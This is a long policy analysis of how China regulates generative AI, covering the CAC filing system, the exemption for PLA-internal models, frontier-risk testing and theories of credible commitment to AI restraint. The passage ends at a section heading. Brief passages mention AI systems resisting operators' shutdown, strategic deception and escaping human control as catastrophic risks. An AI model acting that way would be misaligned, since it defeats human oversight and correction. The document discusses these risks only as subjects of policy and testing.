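A start-up that wants to offer its language model to the public as a chatbot has legal duties that begin with the training data. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, require the company to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information. If people label the data by hand, the company must write clear rules for them and check samples of their work.

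The company then tests itself against a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard names 31 main risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month, that covers every kind of content and every language the service supports, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics. An earlier version of the requirements, from February 2024, had testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and required acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. The last requirement stops a developer from passing by making the chatbot refuse everything.

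Next, the company sends its assessment, list of blocked keywords, test questions and user agreement to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there try out the model and pass the application to the national office. If the national office accepts it, the CAC publishes the service's name and filing number, and the company may launch the chatbot. The company also files its algorithm through the separate online system. Another firm that later builds an app on the approved model usually only has to register with its provincial office.

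The Chinese word for this procedure, *bei'an* (备案), means putting something on file. Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires the assessment and the filing but gives no deadline. In practice the procedure works much like a licence, because a company cannot legally launch a model until it has met the CAC's standards. In an introductory note to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's translators doubt that the harder parts of the standard are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

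The CAC continues to regulate the chatbot after launch. The company has to run a complaints channel, stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the matter. It also has to act against users who break the law and keep records of what they did. When inspectors ask, it must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. If it refuses to correct a violation, or if the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

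### Who falls outside the rules

Under Article 2, the 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered "to the public" in mainland China. The article also excludes companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The list of excluded bodies does not mention the army, but it ends with "etc.", and a military system that serves only soldiers would fall outside the measures anyway because it is not offered to the public.

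The clause has a commercial origin. Han Kun's lawyers compared the final text with the CAC's April 2023 draft and found that the regulators had added the exclusion after public comments. The exclusion spared developers much of the cost of compliance during research and reassured firms that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices. Nothing in the lawyers' account suggests that the drafters had the army in mind. The clause also lets DeepSeek or Alibaba use an unreleased model internally for months without any assessment.

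The clause contains no exception for the armed forces, so a PLA recruitment chatbot that answered questions from the public would come within Article 2 as written. An influence operation aimed at foreigners would fall outside it, so the PLA buyer who wanted a system to make deepfakes in at least ten languages would need no CAC filing if the system ran on a closed network and its audience lived abroad.

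Two laws do mention the military. Under Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law, the Central Military Commission separately regulates "the security protection of military networks", while the CAC and the civilian ministries supervise other networks. The law defines "network" and "network operator" but not "military network", so it is unclear whether a contractor's own servers count as one when they are training a model for the army. Under Article 78, networks that handle state secrets must comply with the secrecy laws as well as the Cybersecurity Law.

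The Data Security Law has a similar clause, but its best-known English translation makes the military's exemption look wider than it is. *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation from Stanford University's DigiChina project, has the Central Military Commission write the measures for military data "according to provisions separate from this Law". In the Chinese text, the commission writes them separately but *on the basis of* the law (依据本法另行制定). An English version on the Cyber Policy Portal is closer, and uses "in accordance with this Law". The commission's rules should therefore follow the law's principles, such as grading data by importance. But civilian regulators have no part in writing them, and the commission would itself judge whether it had followed the law.

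The table compares a public chatbot with a model that the PLA trains and uses entirely within its own networks.

| Duty | Public chatbot | Model used only inside the PLA |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing with the CAC | Required | Exempt |
| Test questions on the 31 risks | Required | Exempt |
| The 2023 measures' rules on training data | Apply | Exempt |
| Labels on AI-made content | Required | Exempt while the content stays inside |
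| Public complaints channel and CAC inspections | Required | Exempt |
| Network security | Cybersecurity Law, under civilian supervisors | Rules of the Central Military Commission |
| Data security | Data Security Law, under civilian supervisors | Rules of the Central Military Commission, based on the law |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | No binding duty | No published binding duty |

A PLA model is still subject to the Party's orders, the secrecy laws and the PLA's own regulations. The PLA may well test its systems thoroughly, since commanders have good reason to avoid software that fails in battle. Outsiders cannot check, because the PLA has published no equivalent of the CAC's standard. The government has published mainly principles on military AI. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of weapon systems, quality control and ways of responding to risks,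 according to a summary in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

Military exemptions are common, and European law has one too. The Chinese exemption reduces safety less than it may appear to, because the rules that exempt the PLA mostly govern what chatbots may tell the public. Filing an uncensored model with the CAC would not make a PLA analyst who uses it any less dangerous. The more serious gap, shown in the last row of the table, is the same for the PLA and private developers.

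### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against enemies. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may be about data leaks, a model that escapes human control, threats to Party rule, or all three. When Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version used both words.

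Content control and catastrophic-risk control are easily confused. Content control covers what a system tells its users, such as whether a chatbot calls Taiwan a country. Catastrophic-risk control covers what a system can do, whoever is using it, such as helping someone make a pathogen, breaking into a power grid or resisting its operators' attempts to shut it down. The two overlap when the danger lies in text, such as instructions for a weapon. A content check at public launch may be early enough to stop offensive answers, but a model that can attack networks is already a risk while its developer is using it internally.

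The CAC's filing system mainly controls content. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of the "core socialist values", the Party's official moral code. The China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write and that sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. In them, advocating human rights could count as a threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China could count as a risk to national security. Other risks on the list would be familiar to foreign regulators.

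Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project's analysis, uses this evidence to argue that the Party puts political security first. Ten of the 17 companies behind the December pledge helped to write the standard, so he takes it as a fair guide to what they meant by the ambiguous term *anquan*. He is responding to a more hopeful view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has argued that Chinese officials are starting to include international concerns, especially existential risk, under *anquan*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China cares about the same risks.

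Both sides can be right, because Colville's evidence is about binding tests and Sheehan's is about policy papers and expert debate. Chinese researchers describe the tests much as Colville does. A November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks used similar methods but covered different subjects. Foreign testers concentrated on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese testers concentrated on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

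Colville also put politically sensitive questions to Chinese models in English, asking three of them to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's recommended some. The sample is tiny, but Colville reached the DeepSeek model through an outside company, OpenRouter, which suggests that the political training was in the model's weights and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website. A PLA unit that downloaded the same weights would get the same behaviour until its engineers trained it out.

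### What exists on frontier risks

No Chinese rule in force requires a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Voluntary frameworks, research and official concern about these risks are growing.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing to an official list of such risks. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It mentions the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the risk of people losing control of advanced systems, and it suggests countermeasures for developers and users. The framework is voluntary guidance, but it may matter more than its legal status implies because drafters of later standards can turn parts of it into tests.

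China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. It brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and others. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In its founding document, the association advocates early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

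Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded from dozens of interviews, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, that the institute's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to have a mandate to test models at home. A later article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), reported that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. A planning official had confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear. Singer and colleagues thought the people involved seemed sincerely worried about AI safety, but attributed the government's support mostly to a wish to take part in international discussions.

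The companies' pledge of December 2024 came from an industry alliance connected to CAICT. Its 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and its text closely followed the commitments developers from several countries had made in Seoul earlier that year. According to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. They also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second, slightly broader round in July 2025. A reader objected in a comment under their article that this was highly misleading, because the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet been due to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed in July how they were carrying out the original pledge. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means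 little. The disclosures are still self-reported, though, and nobody can penalise a signatory for breaking the pledge.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has done the most substantial technical work. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, and an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models based on that framework. Its researchers used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and looked at risks that Chinese testers had rarely studied, such as strategic deception, AI systems that do research on their own, and help with weapons of mass destruction. This was progress, but Elmgren and colleagues still judged the Chinese work far less mature than the British and American work.

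Such results also go out of date quickly. In late 2025 researchers from the laboratory and two partner institutions tested seven frontier models in realistic hacking exercises. None got past working defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat. Within a year Zhipu had released the open-weight model whose hacking ability the House chairmen cited, and no rule required it to have the tests repeated first.

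In a November 2025 report, CAICT described tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. It ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a "medium-low" priority because it judged that the harm would be extreme but was unlikely soon. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

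### What officials were drafting in late 2026

By autumn 2026 senior officials sounded more urgent. In September Chen Yixin, whose Ministry of State Security runs China's civilian intelligence service, called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. The country still had no such law, the business news site Caixin reported. The State Council had announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later programmes were vaguer. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering a model's whole life cycle. Developers and operators would have to disclose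 safety risks, accidents and software vulnerabilities, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. SBS cited Bloomberg's view that Beijing was responding to fears that AI could escape control or be used in cyberattacks.

A life-cycle law could close part of the gap in Article 2, because it would cover development as well as public release. But Wang announced only an intention, and he softened it with transition periods, trial zones that tolerate mistakes and continued support for open AI development, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới (*Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*). Three days later the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica, but no AI law. At the same session it ratified an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang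 had promoted since 2025 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed going much further by giving the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He sees this as a step to take after a general AI law, and he concedes that Chinese lawyers do not agree that such a law is needed. If the drafters copy the network and data laws, they will leave military AI to the Central Military Commission, and Zhou's "safety valve" would not cover it unless they wrote that provision differently.

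The only detailed late-2026 proposal that singles out the strongest models is an export control. The Commerce Ministry has proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of some large models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A model would be covered if its developer had trained it on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety, and if it either had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the size threshold. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export.

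A ministry spokesperson justified the proposed export controls on safety grounds, citing attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. But the controls would apply only when the technology left China. They would not limit what a company may train, how it uses a model at home, or what the PLA may do with one. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and new open-source exports could get automatic licences, so a developer could still release its weights to everyone, including hostile hackers. As drafted, the proposal would do more to protect a Chinese lead than to prevent the misuse the spokesperson described.

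### The regulators' own stake

Seven government bodies, led by the CAC, issued the 2023 measures. They include the NDRC, the science ministry and the industry ministry, which are also responsible for growing China's AI industry. The measures also promote that growth. Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security, and Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, Chinese-made chips and shared computing power.

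Officials who promise AI regulation often also promote the industry. At a press conference on 31 July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing models with around a trillion parameters. Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that he also promised to speed up the AI law. Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) reports that in November the National Data Administration, which sets data policy, published draft rules whose title gave their purpose as promoting AI innovation, and allowed ten days for comments.

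The industry ministry combines the most roles, since both CAICT and the defence-industry agency belong to it. Another of its institutes, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a member of the AI safety association. Singer and colleagues found it the most surprising member, because it had little to do with AI, and suggested that it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development among the safety experts. The center also has a military-industry arm that offers testing services and helps turn "military-civilian innovation" into products. A foreign safety institute dealing with the association is therefore also dealing with a body that works on military-civil fusion, though this does not show that the army directs the association.

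The Party has an explicit role in writing the rules. The CAC, under its Party name, was a principal drafter of the amended Cybersecurity Law, along with the legislature's legal staff, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 3 of the law places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership.

The CAC also learns a lot about models through filing and inspection, and the army might want this information. The rules give some protection against sharing it. Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, officials may use information they obtain while protecting networks only for cybersecurity, and they face disciplinary action if they break this rule. The 2023 measures require inspectors to keep commercial secrets and not "unlawfully" pass them on. This wording permits lawful transfers, and an intelligence agency could argue that the National Intelligence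 Law makes its request lawful. There is no public evidence that the CAC has shared a company's filing with the PLA, but no outside body could find out if it had.

The state also invests in the industry. *Full Stack* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, describes state support at every layer, from chips to robots, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. In October 2026 the industry ministry reported that a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund, apparently the same one, had invested in a first batch of projects. Cities invest too, and funds belonging to Hangzhou took part when Zhipu raised more than a billion yuan in March 2025. RAND still credits private companies with most of the industry's growth and considers some of the state's spending wasteful.

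The CAC itself has stakes in companies through one of the funds on RAND's list, the China Internet Investment Fund, which it set up with the finance ministry in 2017. In 2021 a company owned by the fund and other state investors bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the three seats on its board. Two years later another company linked to the fund took 1 percent of a subsidiary in Alibaba's media business, which is separate from the part of the group that makes Qwen. Chinese regulators call such holdings "special management shares", and foreign journalists usually call them golden shares.

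The 1 percent stake hardly matters as an investment, and the CAC did not need it to control ByteDance, whose services it could already suspend. But a board seat gives the state a regular view of the company's plans and a voice before it makes decisions, which a regulator's formal powers do not. ByteDance has said the sale was a condition for news licences in China. That fits the fund's choice of companies, which are platforms that carry news and video to hundreds of millions of people. So far the golden shares look like another way to control content. There is no public record of a state-appointed director intervening over the safety of an AI model or a sale to the army.

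## What restraint would be, and what makes a promise of it believable

Restraint, in the broad sense, means holding back from building, releasing or using an AI system when one could do so. A country that trains smaller models because it can't buy enough chips is not showing restraint, although it can look that way from outside. Chinese regulators already practise one kind of restraint by keeping a chatbot from the public until its developer has satisfied the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Foreign governments worry more about what the developer and the army do with the same model in private.

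### Five things a state can hold back

A state could promise to limit the release of AI systems, their dangerous capabilities, the size of training runs, military use, or transfer to other countries. Each promise would require different people to comply and would leave the state free to do much else.

| What the state holds back | A possible promise | Who would have to obey | What the state could still do |
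|---|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | No model opens to the public before it passes a safety test | Developers | Use the untested model in private, including in the army |
| Dangerous capabilities | Nobody builds a model that can attack power grids or design pathogens | Developers, state laboratories and the PLA | Build very strong models without those skills, if that is possible |
| Large training runs | Nobody trains a model with more than a set amount of computing | Anyone with enough chips | Use existing models for any purpose, and get more out of smaller runs |
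| Military use | People, not software, decide on a nuclear launch | The PLA and its suppliers | Train and publish the strongest models in the world |
| Transfer to others | No company exports the weights of the strongest models | Developers and cloud companies | Anything it likes at home |

Suppose Beijing promised that no Chinese developer would release a model able to write complete cyber exploits. China could keep that promise while the PLA's Cyberspace Force used such a model every day. Foreign companies might even be in more danger than if the model had been released, because they could not use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Commerce Ministry's proposed export controls are similarly narrow, because they cover only transfers abroad.

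Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cover only part of this range. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to, and they leave out promises never to build such AI. They focus on the United States because they think it might develop such AI well before anyone else, and because a frightened rival might start a war to prevent that. Most of their reasoning would apply to any country that pulled far ahead, including China.

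Promises about dangerous capabilities are especially hard to define. Patell and Guest point out that these capabilities may emerge as a by-product when a model improves overall, so a developer would have to remove them deliberately. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests instead, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training cheaply. Ordinary research adds a further difficulty, because an AI system that is never used on weapons could still help scientists make discoveries that the army later uses to build them.

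### Ways of binding oneself

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be difficult, visible or damaging to whoever made it. Most diplomatic statements fall well short of this. When China's defence minister urges other countries to write shared rules for AI, he gives up nothing and could say the same whatever his government intended to do. Political scientists call such statements "cheap talk". Patell and Guest still give them some weight, because goals that officials emphasise for years are some evidence of what they want, and because governments need regular contact to negotiate anything stronger.

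In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how giving up freedom can make a person's word more valuable. He noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. Governments rarely have a court above them, and a government that controls its own courts can release itself from its own laws. Schelling admitted that nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. He suggested removing the option of breaking the promise instead. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. With AI, that might mean dismantling data centres, which would also destroy their civilian value.

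In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make insincerity harmful to themselves. They "tie hands" when they will suffer later for failing to follow through, usually because people at home will punish them. They "sink costs" when they take on a burden at once, for instance by mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to international bodies, which may commit a state to something or merely signal what it wants. China's ratification of the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization could be a commitment or merely a signal.

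Patell and Guest doubt that sinking costs would work for promises of restraint. A state that secretly plans to break its promise wants its rivals to stay calm while it builds up its strength, so it will give up as much to look harmless as an honest state would, and perhaps more. Tying hands is more promising because only a state that cheats is penalized. But the penalty has to be larger than the gain from cheating, and voters may not want to punish a leader for cheating a foreign rival if their own country benefited.

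Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong added two more kinds of cost. A state pays instalment costs over time whatever it does, as when it maintains a base abroad. It pays reducible costs at the start and can recover them later by doing what it said it would. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise, though nobody has tried this between great powers. In the experiments Quek reports in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, all four kinds of cost made signals more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs worked even when they were low.

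CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models, which tie hands, and licensing and registration requirements, which sink costs. CSET also warns that signals can be noisy and that openness may conflict with privacy and security. China's filing system sinks costs in this sense, but developers bear them mainly to satisfy content rules, so foreigners can learn little from it about restraint on hacking or biological weapons.

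### Rulers, creditors and party colleagues

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989), the classic historical study of a government that learned to keep its word, is about English debt. It describes a loan of about £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, for one year at 10 percent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He did not repay them until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change such terms without Parliament, and judges became independent of the king. Government debt then grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. Lenders had apparently come to trust the state far more, even though it was borrowing much more.

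North and Weingast conclude that a ruler can earn trust either by behaving well for a long time, which has been very rare, or by accepting rules that he cannot escape. Medieval kings mostly honoured their debts, but some robbed their lenders once they found a richer source of money. A ruler fighting for survival also cares less whether anyone will lend to him in ten years. On this view, a state that no outside body can overrule can offer only its reputation as assurance, and that assurance is least reliable in a crisis.

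The English case has limits as a guide to AI treaties. North and Weingast concede that economic conditions also contributed, and that the later Stuarts had borrowed more than £1 million before the Crown partly defaulted in 1672. More importantly, Parliament represented people with money to lend, who could defend the Crown's promise from within the government. Foreign governments have no votes in Beijing or Washington, so even courts and legislatures that effectively protect a country's own citizens may do little to make it keep a promise to a rival.

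Another possible check on a leader is domestic punishment for breaking his word, which political scientists call "audience costs". Voters can impose these costs by removing a leader, so political scientists long assumed that democracies had an advantage. Senior officials in a one-party state may also be able to impose them, if they can organise to remove the leader. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, after securing the support of the secret police. In military disputes between 1946 and 1999, countries threatened by a single-party state resisted about as often as those threatened by a democracy. They resisted much more often when the threat came from a regime in which one man controlled the security services and senior appointments. The theory therefore gives Xi's public promises some weight if foreigners believe his colleagues could still punish him, but very little if they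 believe he rules alone.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, scholars have not directly tested whether political institutions affect the penalty leaders face for backing down, because they cannot measure that penalty separately from regime type. The disputes were also about threats, and an official who would be ashamed to see his leader back down from a threat might be delighted to see him outwit a rival by breaking a promise. Any punishment depends on somebody noticing the breach, and Schelling pointed out that a government cannot stake its reputation on something nobody can observe.

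Powerful AI makes all these devices less reliable. A penalty that looks heavy today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. Leaders and their aims can also change, so even a sincere promise may be broken when dominance becomes tempting. But other governments may not need to be certain that a promise will be kept. They don't know whether AI will ever give anyone a decisive advantage, or how long it would last, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from doing something drastic.

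### When cheating pays

Suppose a state has promised not to do something with AI and is considering doing it in secret. Let B be what it gains if nobody finds out, C what it loses if somebody does, and p the chance that somebody does. To keep things simple, assume that a state that is caught keeps none of the gain. Cheating then brings in B with a chance of 1 − p and costs C with a chance of p. The state does better to comply when:

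pC > (1 − p)B

The two sides are equal when p = B/(B + C). The state complies only if it thinks its chance of being caught is higher than this break-even value. The numbers in the table are invented, and only the ratio of B to C affects the break-even value.

| Gain from a secret breach (B) | Cost if caught (C) | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | One third |
| 20 | 20 | One half |
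| 20 | 40 | One third |
| 100 | 20 | Five sixths |

The party-state both regulates AI and uses it militarily, and the military use raises B, the gain from cheating. A state that only regulated AI would still gain something by cheating, such as exports and prestige for its companies. If military use adds as much again, B doubles from 10 to 20 and the break-even chance of being caught rises from one third to one half. Suppose foreign intelligence agencies would catch 40 percent of breaches. The state that only regulates AI would lose 2 on average by cheating, so it would comply. The state that also has military uses for AI would gain 4 on average, so it would cheat under the same treaty and the same monitoring.

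Other governments could offset this by doubling the penalty, as the third row shows. The last row illustrates the power-shift problem. If a breach might win a lasting lead over every rival, almost no realistic chance of detection would be high enough to deter it.

Military use won't always double the gain from a secret breach. A breach would add little to what the PLA already has when anyone can download the model's weights, but far more when the model is unpublished and well ahead of anything abroad.

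### Whether the companies obey

A state may intend to keep its promise and still fail, because most of the people who train and release frontier models work for companies. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how likely the state is to mean its promise and how likely the companies are to comply if it does. If they count a promise the state doesn't mean as broken, the chance that the promise holds is the product of these two probabilities.

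Two very different governments can deserve almost the same trust. If a state has a 0.8 chance of meaning its promise, but a loose hold on its companies gives them only a 0.6 chance of obeying, the promise would hold 48 percent of the time. If a state with a strong military interest in cheating has only a 0.5 chance of meaning its promise, but its companies have a 0.95 chance of obeying, the promise would hold 47.5 percent of the time. These numbers are also invented, so the half-point difference means nothing.

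The double role can therefore raise or lower credibility. A sincere promise is less likely because the state has more to gain from cheating, but officials may also know more about the companies and have more power to make them obey. In the example, the tightly controlling state's promise is more believable than the loosely governed state's as long as the chance that it is sincere stays above about 51 percent. Only evidence about particular governments can show which effect is larger.

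What makes a promise believable may also depend on the kind of restraint. Developers and cloud companies would have to obey a limit on release, training or transfer, so the state's control over companies matters a great deal. The PLA would have to obey a limit on military use, so power over Alibaba or DeepSeek helps much less. The temptation to cheat is also likely to be greatest in military use. Other governments could reasonably believe a Chinese promise about public release and doubt one about cyber operations.

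### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out false accusations, which is optimistic when Washington and Beijing already disagree about what Alibaba does for the PLA. A government that expects to be accused whatever it does has less reason to comply. Suppose a state that complies still has a 10 percent chance of being blamed and suffering the full penalty. With B at 10 and C at 20, the break-even chance of detection rises from one third to 40 percent.

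Concern for reputation may discourage cheating, because a state that breaks an AI agreement may find it harder to sign one on trade or nuclear weapons. Analysts could include that loss in C if they knew its size, which depends on how much the state expects to need the other side later.

Repeated dealings can do more to change the incentive to cheat. Schelling imagines two people who would each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but who each suspect that the other will cheat. If they split the money into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and whoever cheats loses the other's later payments. Governments could do something similar by exchanging reports of minor AI accidents before they discuss limits on training. This works while every step is small, but it would fail if a single secret breakthrough could decide the whole contest, because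 the winner would no longer need the other side's cooperation.

Leaders may also fear the technology itself. If they think a model could escape their control, they would expect building it in secret to endanger them first. B is then negative, and the state has reason to hold back even if nobody is watching. The fear does not extend to a hacking tool that obeys its operators and harms only foreigners. It is hard to tell how much China's leaders feel this fear, since CAICT ranked loss of control fairly low in 2025 but officials sounded more urgent about AI risks a year later.

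## The case that the double role makes Chinese restraint less credible

Beijing can make AI companies obey, but it is much less clear who could make Beijing obey. Sceptics of Chinese restraint build their case on that difference. It has four premises:

1. Frontier AI gives the party-state military and policing power that it values highly.
2. The regulators answer to the same leaders who want that power.
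3. No court, legislature, newspaper, campaign group or company in China can expose or punish a breach by the state.
4. Civilian models, chips and staff can move to military use quickly and unseen.

The sceptics conclude that a Chinese promise to hold back would bind companies and leave the state free.

AI's military and policing value increases what China's leaders could gain by secretly breaking a promise of restraint. Easy transfer of the technology to the army lowers the chance that anyone would notice. So does the lack of domestic critics, who might also have held leaders accountable for a breach. The regulators responsible for keeping the promise also work for the leaders who would be tempted to break it.

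### Who holds this view

Few writers combine all four premises, though each has firm defenders in Washington. Daniel Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, makes one of the fullest versions of the case in *Red Lines* (2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argues that the Party tolerates no independent centres of power and that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse it. He considers China's AI rules an instrument of political control, and he calls people who want to cooperate with Beijing on shared AI risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses the subject of safety.

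The paper gives his own view, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. His six recommendations deal with testing Chinese models, warning their users and sharing information with allies, and none is about agreements with Beijing. The two Republican chairmen who wrote the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report are about as firm, writing that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

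Other writers accept part of the argument but draw milder conclusions. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, cited the PLA's purchasing requests in arguing for tighter chip controls. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, makes most of the argument about the absence of domestic critics, but she thinks some cooperation between Washington and Beijing on AI is necessary.

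### Frontier models or cheap ones

The PLA wants language models. McFaul and Bresnick found one unit that wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for propaganda and "psychological attack". China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, so the PLA has a stake in how good those models become.

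Police and censors also have uses for AI models. Remler describes a leaked dataset, found on a server linked to Baidu, with instructions for models to sort online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". The surveillance companies SenseTime and iFlytek have used DeepSeek's R1 and other models to improve their products.

But sorting social media posts does not take a frontier model, and many observers doubt that China's leaders care much about the frontier. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the tone of the new five-year plan on AI "remarkably subdued". According to AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Chinese policymakers are far more concerned with spreading AI in the near term than with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's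 "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke, a Chinese scholar of AI policy, said that the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 never mentions AGI, which he took as a sign that the government puts more weight on getting AI into production and daily life.

The army seems to behave in much the same way. It experiments cheaply with what is available rather than waiting for breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises an article by three of the Georgetown researchers.

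The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China's leadership wants both to deploy AI and to pursue AGI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore AI's "uncharted zones", and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the advantage. Beijing's city government backed a new institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures for exploring new paths towards AGI in 2023. In this account, sales and everyday uses fund frontier research, which keeps China from depending on foreigners. The Wire China also calls it a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment means Chinese laboratories have given up on the frontier.

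There is good evidence that Chinese leaders want strong general models of their own, but much weaker evidence that they would sacrifice almost anything to get superhuman AI. The Jamestown article treats the AI Plus plan as a statement of AGI policy, but identifies only "AGI-adjacent" capabilities in the plan. The Chinese term in the city documents, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI".

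This uncertainty affects some promises more than others. If the PLA is satisfied with small, cheap models, a cap on the largest training runs would hinder it little at first, and Beijing could keep such a promise fairly easily. The cap would hinder the PLA more later, because developers distil many small models from larger ones. A promise to keep AI out of cyber operations would be hard to keep whether or not small models are enough, because the PLA is already asking for models to use in those operations.

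### Whether agencies check one another

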